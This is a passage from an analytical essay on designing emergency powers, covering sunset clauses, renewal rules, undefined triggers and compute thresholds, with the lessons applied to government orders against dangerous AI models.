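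Most governments think they did, but Russia and China deny that the three European states validly activated the snapback, and say that the Council's role ended when resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. The permanent members were still arguing about this in June 2026, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. The committee that should supervise the sanctions had no chair. A port official deciding whether to search an Iranian cargo could get opposite answers from Washington and Beijing about whether any sanctions applied.

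On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a one-year renewal for the panel of experts that was meant to monitor the sanctions. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that eleven members voted for the renewal. The panel's mandate had an end date, so a veto was enough to stop it. The sanctions had no end date, and Britain's ambassador insisted that they remained "fully in force". Russia had also vetoed the renewal of the panel on North Korea in March 2024. In both cases, the Council had set an end date for the panel gathering the evidence but not for the sanctions, so the sanctions could outlast the experts best placed to advise on whether they were still needed.

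An end date can also push officials to use a power while they still have it, even if they would otherwise have preferred to negotiate for another six months. The three European governments made their complaint about seven weeks before resolution 2231 and its snapback were due to expire. They had serious grounds, since Iran had exceeded the agreement's limits and restricted inspections, and they had offered to extend the resolution if Iran changed course. But they would have lost the power if they had let the resolution expire.

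### One signature a year

American presidents used to declare emergencies and leave them in force. President Truman declared one over the Korean War in 1950, and the Kennedy administration later relied on it for an embargo against Cuba (Ackerman, *The Emergency Constitution*, 2004). By the mid-1970s four emergencies were in effect, the oldest dating from the banking crisis of 1933.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 was supposed to stop this. It ended the old emergencies and made each new one lapse after a year unless the president renewed it. It also allowed Congress to end an emergency by a majority vote in both houses, without the president's consent, and required each house to meet every six months to consider doing so. The House of Representatives rejected a stricter proposal that would have ended an emergency after thirty days unless Congress voted to extend it.

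To renew an emergency, a president need only publish a notice in the *Federal Register* and inform Congress. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Iran released the last hostages in January 1981, but presidents have renewed the emergency every year since. Their stated reasons are that relations with Iran are not back to normal and that the two countries are still carrying out the agreements that freed the hostages. These may justify keeping some legal powers over Iranian property, but they are not the danger that Carter declared. Because the Act does not define an emergency, a president can replace one reason with another without showing that the new one qualifies.

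Roughly fifty national emergencies are now in force, most of them supporting economic sanctions. Their survival shows that a yearly expiry date has little effect when the person who declared the emergency can renew it alone. It does not prove that presidents have overridden Congress, because many of these sanctions are popular there.

A deportation case took away Congress's power to end an emergency without presenting the measure to the president. Jagdish Rai Chadha, a student born in Kenya, had overstayed his visa. Immigration officials let him stay in the United States, but the House of Representatives overruled them with a "legislative veto". In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that such vetoes were unconstitutional because both houses must pass any measure that changes people's legal rights and then present it to the president. The provision for ending emergencies by a vote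 of both houses also bypassed the president, so Congress replaced it in 1985 with one that requires a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

With every member voting, ending an emergency under the 1976 rule took 218 representatives and 51 senators. Since 1985, ending one over the president's objection has taken 290 representatives and 67 senators, because overriding a veto requires two-thirds of both houses. A president therefore needs the support of only 34 senators or 146 representatives to keep an emergency in force.

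In 2019 Congress tried to end the emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border. The House passed a resolution to end it by 245 to 182, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41 on 14 March, but Trump vetoed it. On 26 March the House voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of two-thirds. Under the original rule, the Senate vote would have ended the emergency. Instead it lasted until President Biden revoked it in January 2021. Trump declared a new one on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

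Congress can end an emergency if the president signs its resolution, as Biden did for COVID-19 in April 2023. But congressional leaders don't always want a vote. By 2004 neither house had ever held one of the six-monthly meetings that the Act requires, according to Ackerman, and the courts had offered no remedy. The Act sets deadlines, in calendar days, for voting on a resolution to end an emergency. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule that the rest of that year's session would not count as calendar days for resolutions against Trump's first tariff emergencies.

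### Expiry in Britain and at the WHO

British ministers cannot renew an emergency so easily. Regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act lapse thirty days after ministers make them. Ministers must also put them before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can, and they lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Ministers can make new regulations when the old ones expire, but they must repeat the process. The finding of an emergency is part of the regulations rather than a separate declaration, so it lapses with them.

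A government with a solid majority will usually win the vote in the Commons. It may have more trouble in the Lords, where no party has had a majority since 1999. Ministers have never used these powers, so nobody knows how strict either House would be.

At the WHO, the three-month limit applies to the recommendations, which the director-general can extend after hearing the Emergency Committee again. The emergency itself continues until the director-general ends it. When the polio emergency began in May 2014, the virus was spreading between countries during what should have been its quiet season. In 2021 the world recorded only six cases of wild polio, although outbreaks of vaccine-derived strains were more common. More than eleven years after the declaration, the committee was still advising the director-general to continue the emergency. It had acknowledged concern about how long the emergency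 had lasted, but it also feared that governments would relax before eradicating the disease.

As with Ebola in 2019, the committee considered the likely effects of the decision as well as the outbreak itself. By that standard, an emergency could last until the final case, and perhaps for some years afterwards while officials confirmed there were no more.

The rules compare as follows. In the Security Council rows, "nine votes" means nine votes with no veto.

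| Decision | If nobody acts | To keep it in force | To end it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council measure with no end date | Continues | No vote needed | Nine votes |
| Security Council measure with a sunset clause | Ends on the set date | Nine votes | Nine votes |
| Relief from the Iran sanctions, after a complaint | Ends after 30 days, and the sanctions return | Nine votes | No quicker route |
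| US national emergency | Ends after one year | A notice from the president | The president, or a joint resolution, which needs two-thirds of both houses if the president vetoes it |
| British emergency regulations | End after 30 days, or sooner without Parliament's approval | New regulations and the approval of both Houses | Ministers, or a vote of both Houses |
| WHO recommendations | End after three months | The director-general | The director-general |
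| WHO emergency | Continues | No decision needed | The director-general |

### Ackerman's rising majorities

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, wanted each renewal of emergency powers to be harder than the last. The powers he had in mind would let the government detain terrorist suspects without the usual evidence. He thought they could calm a panic and prevent a second attack, but expected politicians to hold on to them.

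Under Ackerman's proposal, the president could act alone for a week, or for two weeks at most if the legislature had to be recalled. A simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would need 60%, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. With two-month periods throughout, the 80% rule would apply from about six months after the first vote. In a full Senate, 21 members could then end the emergency by voting against an extension, whereas today 34 can help a president keep one. Ackerman wrote in The American Prospect that he had no stake in the exact figures.

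Ackerman expected the rising majorities to affect behaviour early. A president who would soon need the opposition's votes would use the powers more cautiously. Legislators who had supported the emergency twice could oppose it the third time without looking weak. But a president might hide embarrassing facts to win those votes, so Ackerman wanted opposition parties to hold most of the seats on the oversight committees, with immediate access to all documents.

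South Africa already had a simpler version. Its constitution allows a simple majority to approve an emergency for up to 21 days and then extend it for up to three months. Every later extension needs a 60% majority. Ackerman admired the rule but noted that the governing African National Congress then held 266 of the 400 seats, so it could pass those extensions on its own.

Ackerman also doubted that a written definition would stop a president during a panic, because "lawyers are cheap" and can stretch the words. The definition would matter more at the third or fourth renewal, when the panic had faded and undecided legislators were looking for a reason to vote no. If he is right, much of the harm from an undefined trigger comes months after the emergency begins, because those legislators have no agreed standard to cite.

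Some critics rejected the whole approach. Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, attacked it on moral grounds, and Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, distrusted any talk of leaving the Constitution behind in emergencies. Preventive detention made these objections especially serious. They have less force against an order to take a model offline, which may cost a company a lot of money but doesn't imprison anyone.

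A more practical objection is that the danger may outlast the majority needed to extend the emergency. Ackerman criticised Poland's constitution, which allows an emergency of ninety days and a single extension of sixty, for ending emergencies "regardless of real-world conditions". He thought such a gap between law and reality encourages officials to break the law. His own scheme could produce the same gap, since a fifth of the legislature could end an emergency that everyone else considered real. He replied that repeated attacks would keep the majorities high, but conceded that his design suited occasional attacks better than years of continuous violence. Some AI dangers might be continuous without producing visible attacks that would sustain an 80% majority.

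### Ending an AI emergency

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that can help a novice make a chemical weapon. Thousands of people download the file within a day. The government declares an emergency, orders websites to remove the file and requires chemical suppliers to check their customers more carefully. A year later, the copies still exist and are just as dangerous. A sunset clause would end the suppliers' duties anyway, so a standing determination looks like the better choice.

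A standing determination is a better choice only if the government has nothing else to rely on. Permanent law should deal with a danger that never passes. Emergency powers are useful in the first weeks, when no statute covers the file, and a year should give the legislature time to pass one. A standing determination removes the pressure to legislate, as the long American emergency over export controls suggests. A deadlocked legislature might let the year run out without passing anything, but letting it vote for an extension would deal with that better than an emergency with no end date, as long as the required majority did not rise to 80%.

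Standing determinations also stop companies from waiting for an order to expire. If an order against a model is certain to end in ninety days, its developer can leave the fault unfixed, keep working on the next version and relaunch on the ninety-first day. If the order has no end date, the developer must first persuade someone to revoke it. This is a good argument against a time limit that officials cannot extend, but a much weaker one against a renewable limit, because the developer cannot count on the order lapsing, especially in the United States, where the president can renew an emergency with one signature.

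The case against standing determinations is that the evidence for them goes out of date. A finding covers an AI model with the safeguards it had on a particular day. Within months, the developer may have rebuilt those safeguards, rivals may be offering the same capability, and most customers may have moved to a successor that the finding doesn't cover. Officials could then keep a fairly harmless model offline while a more dangerous one stays on sale. If Anthropic was right that other companies' public models could already find the same flaws as Fable 5, the finding against Fable 5 was already out of date when it was made.

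An undefined trigger makes the problem worse. An official who never had to say what made a model dangerous has no standard for checking a developer's claim to have fixed it. She also has a personal reason to delay, because people will know she lifted the order if somebody then uses the model in an attack, but few will notice the benefits lost while it stays offline. The Californian proposal would require officials to rescind an order once the danger had passed, but they would have to judge that using the same vague words under which they had issued it.

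A review date is the mildest remedy, because someone must look at the order again but it continues if they do nothing. The Security Council reviewed the Iraq sanctions regularly for years, and Congress for decades ignored its duty to review national emergencies. A review of an AI order would be more useful if the reviewers had to publish new test results, since the developer and outside researchers could then dispute them, but the official could still do nothing.

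Under a sunset clause, an order ends unless it is renewed. The clause works best when renewal depends on someone other than the official who made the determination, as in Britain. A thirty-day limit would suit an order against a single model that its developer still controls, because testers can learn a good deal about a new safeguard in that time. It would be too short for an order covering published weights, because officials would repeat the same facts every month and legislators would soon stop reading them.

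Officials can also say at the start what would end the measure. Galbraith gives two examples from the Security Council. In 1995 the Council decided to end sanctions a fixed time after the Secretary-General reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had signed the Dayton peace agreement. In 1999 it decided to end certain sanctions on the Taliban once he reported that they had handed over Osama bin Laden for trial. Both conditions were easy to check, and once they were met, no member could use its veto to keep the sanctions in place. Under the promise to Iraq, a member could still veto the end of the export ban, because the ban would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed.

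For an AI model, the order might end when a named testing institute reports that its staff could no longer get the model to give the forbidden help after trying for a set number of hours. Officials can write such a condition even if they cannot define dangerous AI in general, because they are dealing with one model and know what alarmed them about it.

Exit conditions have their own faults. A developer may repair only what the institute tests and leave a similar weakness elsewhere. Events can also make a condition impossible to meet, as happened when American forces killed bin Laden in 2011. The Council combined a condition with an end date in 2001, when it imposed sanctions on Liberia for one year and made any extension depend partly on whether Liberia had complied. Galbraith doubts that such a standard is enforceable, but Liberia at least knew what it had to do, and the sanctions would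 not continue merely because the Council had failed to agree.

No developer could meet a condition that required every copy of a published file to disappear. If officials cannot write a condition that anyone could satisfy, the danger is probably permanent and they should ask for legislation.

Governments may also hesitate to lift an order early for fear that the developer will then weaken its safeguards. A snapback could help by restoring the order automatically if the institute reported that the safeguards were gone, unless the legislature voted within thirty days to leave the model online. Under resolution 2231, a state's own belief that Iran had broken the agreement was enough to trigger a snapback, and the permanent members still dispute the result. An independent test would give the developer and its government less to dispute, provided both had accepted the institute beforehand.

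## What undefined triggers cost in legitimacy and predictability

An undefined trigger lets officials act against a danger that nobody foresaw, but it can make their decisions harder to predict and justify. An emergency power is predictable to the extent that the people it affects can foresee when officials will use it. It is legitimate to the extent that those people have reason to accept the officials' decision, even if they would have preferred a different one. People's reactions don't show whether a decision is legitimate, because a frightened public may support an order that nobody has justified, and a company may fight a justified order because it is losing money.

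Legitimacy and predictability can each be missing without the other. Suppose the engineer's brother runs a ferry, and she declares the bridge "unsafe" whenever he is short of passengers. The haulage firm could soon predict the closures, but it would have no reason to accept them. Similarly, anyone can predict that a permanent member of the Security Council would probably veto a finding against one of its own AI companies, but the veto would give other governments no reason to think the company's model was safe.

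The opposite happened with Ebola. Few lawyers would have predicted in early 2014 that the Council would call an epidemic a threat to the peace. When it did that September, about 130 states co-sponsored the resolution. The Council had explained the danger, and the worst-affected countries had asked the UN for help.

### The rule-of-law argument

Critics of undefined triggers usually appeal to the rule of law, the principle that officials should act under known, general rules that bind them too. Their argument runs as follows:

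1. Fair notice: people should be able to tell beforehand what could lead officials to use a power against them.
2. Limits on discretion: an official's power should end somewhere, and others should be able to see where.
3. Equal treatment: officials should treat like cases alike.
4. Reviewability: somebody independent should be able to check whether the official was right to act.
5. A trigger without a test gives no notice, sets no visible limit, does not indicate which cases are alike, and leaves a reviewer nothing to check the finding against.

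Legislators should therefore not attach emergency powers to undefined triggers.

Few people reject the four principles outright. People disagree about how much the principles should count in an emergency, and whether only a definition can satisfy them.

### Fair notice and evasion

Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, American courts strike down a law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that it invites arbitrary enforcement. In *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972), the Supreme Court considered a Florida vagrancy ordinance that covered "rogues and vagabonds", habitual loafers and people strolling about without a lawful purpose. Police had used it to arrest, among others, two black men and two white women driving to a nightclub. The court struck down the ordinance for both reasons.

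The European Court of Human Rights applies a similar test. In *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979), it held that a law restricting rights must be precise enough for people to reasonably foresee the consequences of their actions, with legal advice if necessary. The Court did not require certainty, because that would make the law too rigid.

These doctrines fit emergency triggers rather awkwardly. When an unsafe bridge is closed, a driver is fined for passing the barrier, which gives him notice. Anthropic likewise understood the order against Fable 5 well enough to obey it the same evening, but it had no notice of what would trigger such an order, so it could not have avoided one by testing for the fault or delaying the launch. American courts also tolerate more vagueness in laws that regulate businesses, partly because a company can ask the regulator what a law means. That assumes the regulator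 knows the answer and is willing to give it. Just Security warned that unless the government considered broader safety rules, the Commerce Department might have no alternative but to issue further private, one-off orders.

A lack of notice is less unjust here than in criminal law, because nobody goes to prison for guessing wrong about what "dangerous" means. But it is still expensive for a company that has spent a year preparing to launch a model.

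One reply is that a published definition makes evasion easier. The committee at San Francisco feared this in 1945, and it happened recently with computer chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on computing power and on the speed of their connections to other chips. Within weeks Nvidia was offering the A800, which computed about as fast as a banned model but had slower connections that put it just below the limits. The government revised the limits a year later.

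Nvidia complied with a rule that measured the wrong thing. When a rule measures the danger itself, people who stay just inside the line are doing what the legislators wanted. If a by-law forbids a bridge deck to sag by forty millimetres, an owner who keeps the sag below that is not evading the by-law. The evasion argument is therefore strong against thresholds that only stand in for the danger, and much weaker against definitions of the danger itself. Officials can also publish a definition while keeping some of their detection methods secret, as tax authorities do when they publish the tax code but not how they choose whom to audit.

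### Can anyone define an emergency in advance?

In *Federalist* No. 23 (1787), one of the essays urging Americans to adopt their new constitution, Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument against limiting the powers needed for defence, which is that it is "impossible to foresee or define the extent and variety of national exigencies". He was defending the powers of the federal government as a whole, including Congress, not a president's freedom to declare emergencies. Although he thought the danger could not be defined, he accepted other ways of controlling the power. The constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time, a limit he praised in a later essay.

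The European Court of Human Rights partly agrees with him. In *Kennedy v. United Kingdom* (2010), a case about the secret interception of communications, it accepted that a statute could refer to "national security" without defining it fully, because threats may be unanticipated. It then looked closely at the safeguards, such as time limits on warrants and independent oversight.

Hamilton's point is about causes, which are indeed hard to list. But one can define an emergency by what is at stake without knowing the cause. In 1984, 31 experts in international law met in Siracusa, Sicily, to do this for human rights treaties, which let states suspend some rights when an emergency threatens "the life of the nation". AAICJ's *Siracusa Principles*, published by the American lawyers' association that called the meeting, complains that governments had very often used such emergencies as a pretext.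 In the text quoted by the Carter Center, an American human rights organisation, a danger meets the test only if it is exceptional, is actual or imminent, and does both of the following:

1. It affects the whole population and at least part of the country's territory.
2. It threatens people's physical safety, the country's independence or territory, or the basic functioning of the institutions that protect rights.

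The test does not mention war, disease or software, so it could cover an AI system that disabled hospitals and courts across a country. It would not cover a model that could do this but had shown no sign of doing so, because the danger must at least be imminent. The principles are not binding, and "exceptional" and "basic functioning" are open to interpretation. But these terms still exclude many events, such as a local riot or a scandal that only embarrasses the government.

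Two American law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, reject this kind of limit for a different reason. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that judges and legislators should defer to the executive in an emergency because it knows more and can act faster. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they add that statutes hardly restrain a president in a crisis. In their view, the main restraints are elections, public opinion and the president's need for credibility.

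Judges probably seldom stop the use of emergency powers in the first days of an emergency, and the courts' treatment of the border wall and the tariffs fits that view fairly well. Public opinion can restrain officials instead, but only if the public knows what they have done and why, and the Commerce Department did not publish its order against Fable 5. Elections also protect majorities better than they protect foreigners, unpopular minorities or a single company.

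A British search power provides some evidence that the wording of a trigger matters. Under section 44 of the Terrorism Act 2000, a senior police officer could authorise searches across an area if he considered it "expedient" for preventing terrorism. Officers could then search anybody there without suspicion. Each authorisation lasted up to 28 days, but the police renewed the one for London continuously for years. In 2003 they searched Kevin Gillan, who was on his way to protest at an arms fair, and Pennie Quinton, a journalist who had come to film the protest.

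The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Gillan and Quinton v. United Kingdom* (2010) that the stop-and-search power lacked adequate limits. It noted that "expedient" means no more than helpful, and that black and Asian people were disproportionately likely to be searched. In the busiest years, the police carried out more than 100,000 of these searches, and the government's reviewer of terrorism law found that none of them related to a terrorism offence.

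Under the replacement, which Parliament made permanent in 2012, the senior officer must reasonably suspect that an act of terrorism will take place and consider the searches necessary. The police did not use the new power until September 2017, after a bomb partly exploded on a London Underground train. The new trigger was not the only reason, since Parliament had also shortened the authorisations to 14 days and the court case had embarrassed the police. Although neither version defined every possible attack, Parliament tightened the trigger by raising what an officer had to believe before acting, and a drafter could do the same for AI.

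### Reasons instead of definitions

David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher at the University of Toronto, thinks officials can respect the rule of law in an emergency even without a detailed definition. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), he argues that legality depends on officials giving reasons that an independent body can test. He warns against "black holes", where no law controls officials, and "grey holes", where the law seems to control them but hardly does. He considers grey holes worse because they give officials a cover of legality.

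This reply partly answers the argument from equal treatment. If the engineer must publish her reasons for closing one bridge, a haulage firm can ask why she left another open with the same crack. After a few such decisions, "unsafe" will have a fairly settled meaning even though the by-law never defined it. But the first firm affected by a closure has no earlier cases to cite. An AI power may be used so rarely that there is never a second case, and a secret order gives later firms nothing to cite. Without published reasons, for instance, Anthropic could not show that the government had treated Fable 5 differently from similar models.

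Dyzenhaus's approach also needs reviewers who are willing to test officials' reasons. In *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009), Vermeule answered that grey holes are inevitable because judges apply elastic tests such as "reasonable" more leniently in an emergency. If he is right, an undefined trigger and lenient review make each other worse, because judges are reluctant to supply the test that officials lack.

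In Canada, a statutory definition gave judges grounds to rule against the government's use of emergency powers. In February 2022 lorry drivers protesting against COVID-19 rules blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. The government declared a public order emergency, which lasted nine days, and had banks freeze some protesters' accounts. Canada's Emergencies Act allows such a declaration only when there is a threat to security as defined in another statute. The part of that definition relevant here covers serious violence, or the threat of it, for a political or similar purpose. In January 2024 a federal judge ruled the declaration unreasonable. He accepted that the blockades had harmed the economy, but economic harm was not part of the definition. An appeal court agreed with him in January 2026.

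American judges let President Trump decide whether there was an emergency at the Mexican border. The Canadian judge could review the declaration because Parliament had defined an emergency in law. But he ruled against the government almost two years after the emergency ended, and a public inquiry led by another judge had already concluded, with some reluctance, that the government met the legal test. Reviewers can check a declaration against a definition, but they can still disagree about whether it was met, and their decision may come too late to help anyone.

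The *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation of Provisions*, in the version circulated by the UN Economic and Social Council, require a government to proclaim an emergency officially, under procedures laid down beforehand, and to tell other states its reasons. The government must also assess separately whether each measure is necessary, and it bears the burden of justifying them. These duties would take an official a few hours of writing, which is tolerable in most emergencies, and she could publish the reasons the next day if the danger could not wait.

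### Terrorism after resolution 1373

The Security Council's resolution 1373 is the largest test so far of how governments act when a danger is undefined. The Council adopted it unanimously on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. It obliged every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets, deny them safe haven and treat terrorist acts as serious offences. Each government had ninety days to report its actions to a new committee.

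UN Security Council Resolution 1373, adopted in 2001, does not define terrorism. Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador who first chaired the committee monitoring compliance, told diplomats that "what looks, smells and kills like terrorism is terrorism." The Council could have used the definition in a 1999 UN treaty on terrorist financing, from which it borrowed several of the resolution's duties. But states had argued for decades over whether armed resistance to foreign occupation counted as terrorism, and reopening that argument might have lost the resolution votes.

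Each government therefore supplied its own definition. Martin Scheinin, the first UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, warned in 2005 that calls to fight terrorism without defining it left the term open to deliberate misuse. After visiting Turkey in 2006, he criticised a law that defined terrorism mainly by its aims, so that people could be classed as terrorists without taking any part in violence. His successor, Ben Emmerson, visited Saudi Arabia in 2017 and found that the authorities had used a 2014 law against peaceful critics and human rights defenders. That law defined terrorism to include disturbing public order and damaging the state's reputation.

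The next rapporteur, Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, reported in 2019 that about two-thirds of the relevant letters her office had sent to governments since 2005 concerned measures against civil society, such as charities, journalists and activists. The letters show that the abuses were not confined to a few countries, though they are not a random sample of terrorism cases, because the rapporteurs write when somebody alleges an abuse.

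It is harder to say how much of this the missing definition caused. Turkey's law dates from 1991, ten years before the resolution, and the Saudi government could imprison its critics without the resolution. But the resolution let such governments describe a repressive law as compliance with a binding duty, and the Security Council's committee had no agreed definition with which to contradict them.

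The Council supplied part of a definition three years later. In September 2004 militants took more than 1,000 hostages at a school in Beslan, Russia, and over 330 people died. In resolution 1566, adopted unanimously that October, the Council condemned acts with three features:

1. The people responsible intend to cause death or serious injury, or they take hostages.
2. Their purpose is to spread terror, intimidate a population, or compel a government or international organisation to do something.
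3. The act is already an offence under one of the international treaties against terrorism.

Scheinin recommended that states count an act as terrorism only if it had all three features. The Saudi offence of damaging the state's reputation would have met none of them. But the resolution did not present the three features as a definition or require states to adopt them, and by the time it passed, every UN member had reported to the committee at least once on its laws. The Saudi law came ten years after the resolution.

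If the Council ordered states to suppress "dangerous AI" in the week after a disaster, some governments would probably apply the phrase to chatbots that criticised them. A definition agreed three years later would have to displace laws that officials were already using.

### The EU's crisis mechanism

The European Union had a similar argument before its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, took effect. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, negotiators amended the draft to let the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand action from the largest platforms in a crisis. That April, a coalition of digital-rights groups objected that the Commission could in effect declare an emergency across the EU on its own, with no firm time limit.

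The negotiators changed who could use the mechanism and for how long. Under Article 36 of the final act, the Commission can act only on the recommendation of a board of national regulators. Its demands must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and they can last up to three months, which it can extend by up to three more. It must publish its decision and report to the European Parliament. It can require a platform to assess its own contribution to the threat, take effective measures and report back, but the platform chooses the measures.

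The trigger remained broad. A crisis occurs when "extraordinary circumstances lead to a serious threat to public security or public health" in the EU or a significant part of it. The preamble lists armed conflict, terrorism, earthquakes and pandemics as examples, but other events can qualify. The objections therefore improved the mechanism's legitimacy more than its predictability. Platforms still can't tell which events will count as a crisis, but they know that the Commission can't decide alone, that they will see the reasons, and that they will keep some control over the response.

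### Hanson and Kidron on chatbots

On 18 March 2026 the British House of Lords debated a non-emergency power that raised the same question. Some AI chatbots were outside the Online Safety Act 2023 because they neither searched the internet nor let users share content with each other. The government wanted ministers to be able to bring these chatbots under the act by regulation, including by amending the act itself. British lawyers call a power to amend an act by regulation a Henry VIII power, after the king's preference for legislating by proclamation.

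The government's amendment covered any internet service that could generate AI content, even if only part of the service did so. Home Office minister Lord Hanson defended this breadth by saying that "there is no stable technological line that separates one category of chatbot from another", according to de Wolfe's *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots that promote*. In Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Lady Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns for children's safety online, called the amendment "limitless in wording but uncertain in application". Officials had told her they meant to narrow the scope later, but could not guarantee that the final rules would cover generative AI or search at all.

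She complained that a broad law hurts the people it should protect as well as the companies it regulates. Neither a company nor the parents of children using its chatbot could know whether ministers would ever regulate the chatbot.

The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) defended the power as "appropriately constrained and predictable". Ministers could use it only to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI to commit or facilitate certain serious crimes, and the duties they imposed had to resemble existing ones. These limits make "limitless" a less convincing description. The government had left the technology undefined but specified the kind of harm. Hanson's argument that chatbots are hard to classify justifies leaving the technology undefined, but not the harm.

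Despite her criticism, Kidron's own proposal was imprecise. She wanted to make it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to supply a chatbot that produced content promoting terrorism or that "threatens national security". Her amendment did not define that phrase. According to Hansard, Lord Davies, speaking for the Conservatives, asked whether the engineer, the chief executive or the investors would be liable. A criminal offence needs clearer answers to such questions than a power to make regulations does, because people can go to prison for the offence.

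Peers backed Kidron's amendment by 203 votes to 148, then the government's by 83 to 64. The following month the government offered a progress report by the end of the year, which Kidron dismissed as "process, not action" (Hansard). The government's power became law on 29 April, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026).

Much of the opposition concerned who would decide. Parliament can approve or reject the regulations but cannot amend them. Yan (2026), in *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*, quotes Owen Bennett, a former official at the communications regulator Ofcom, who thought the act survived controversy because governments could claim it came from public opinion. He feared they would lose that claim if the minister of the day could rewrite the act. Elena Martellozzo, a criminologist, replied that the amendments "aren't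 necessarily a blank cheque" because they concerned specific harms. Lord Davies added that a future government could use the power to remove rules on AI, so even people who trusted the present ministers had a reason to worry.

### When defining in advance pays

The economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow argues in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to study the problem beforehand. Standards usually cost more to use, because the people subject to them and the officials or judges who apply them must work out what they require. Legislators bear the cost of creating a rule once, while the cost of interpreting a standard recurs each time someone has to interpret it. A rule is therefore the better choice when the law will apply often.

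Suppose a country wants a trigger for shutting down dangerous AI models. These figures are invented. An undefined phrase costs £2 million to enact, and a definition with supporting tests costs £12 million. Before each launch, a company must work out whether its model might meet the trigger. This costs £300,000 in legal advice and testing under the undefined phrase, but only £100,000 under the definition. The total costs are:

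| Launches | Definition | Undefined phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | £13 million | £5 million |
| 50 | £17 million | £17 million |
| 200 | £32 million | £62 million |

After 50 launches, the definition has saved as much as it cost. This holds even if the government never shuts down a model, because emergencies are rare but companies consider the trigger at every launch. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with a law when they can cheaply find out what it requires. If companies run the tests before launching their models, they will prevent some emergencies.

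The undefined phrase can be cheaper when there are many kinds of AI danger. Suppose there are five, and each costs £10 million to define. The definitions would now cost £52 million to enact and £72 million in total over 200 launches, £10 million more than the phrase. If only one of the dangers ever materialised, much of the work on definitions would be wasted, whereas officials using the phrase would have to study only that one.

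Very costly events can outweigh such savings even when they are unlikely. The single definition discussed earlier saved £30 million over 200 launches. Suppose there is also a 5% chance of an emergency in which failing to act in time would cost £10 billion. If the definition makes that failure one percentage point more likely in an emergency, perhaps because it omits the danger that occurs, its expected cost rises by £5 million. An increase of six percentage points would cancel the saving. If failure would cost £1 trillion, an increase of 0.06 points would be enough.

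The same calculation can equally favor defined triggers for catastrophes. An official with no test to apply may hesitate while a model copies itself, and a definition that made such a failure slightly less likely would be worth far more than it cost to write. With stakes this high, the result depends almost entirely on which kind of trigger leads officials to fail more often, and nobody has data on that. Kaplow's comparison is therefore more useful for milder measures that apply often, such as a duty to report incidents, than for a shutdown that a government might order once in a generation.

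Waiting also has less of an advantage in an emergency, because an official facing a rogue model lacks the evidence and the months that a judge has after an accident. By then, every leading developer may have launched a model with the same weakness, and an official who would have forbidden the first one would have to either accept the weakness or take most of the industry offline.

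## Defining danger by what a system can do

If officials wait until an AI system hurts people, they may no longer be able to stop it. Drafters have therefore tried to define dangerous AI by features that someone can check beforehand, such as how much computing power was used to build a model, how it performs in tests, or whether it surpasses humans.

### Computing power

Researchers estimate the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model by multiplying the number of parameters used for each token (a fragment of text) by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each one. That makes about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 33 followed by 23 zeros.

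The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers count the operations themselves and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that they will. They can argue that their model is an exception. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models above 10^26 operations and also relies on developers' own figures.

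In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, published a draft treaty with much lower limits. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of an existing model above 10^23. An international technical body would check compliance, mainly by tracking AI chips. The earlier treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their limits anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25. Some add a higher limit, above which only a joint international laboratory could train models.

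The main advantage of counting operations is that a developer can do it before training begins, when there is no model to test. The chips used for training are also physical objects that few companies make, so inspectors can find them and governments can withhold them. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, so supporters usually describe a computing threshold as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer examination.

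But that tendency has large exceptions. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in July 2024. Five months later, DeepSeek reported that V3 did better on most tests with less than a tenth of the computation. The EU threshold covers only the weaker of these two models. California's threshold covers neither, but it would cover a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations and performed poorly because of a training mistake. MIRI's limit would have forbidden Llama 3.1 and V3, and probably the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, which few people now consider dangerous.

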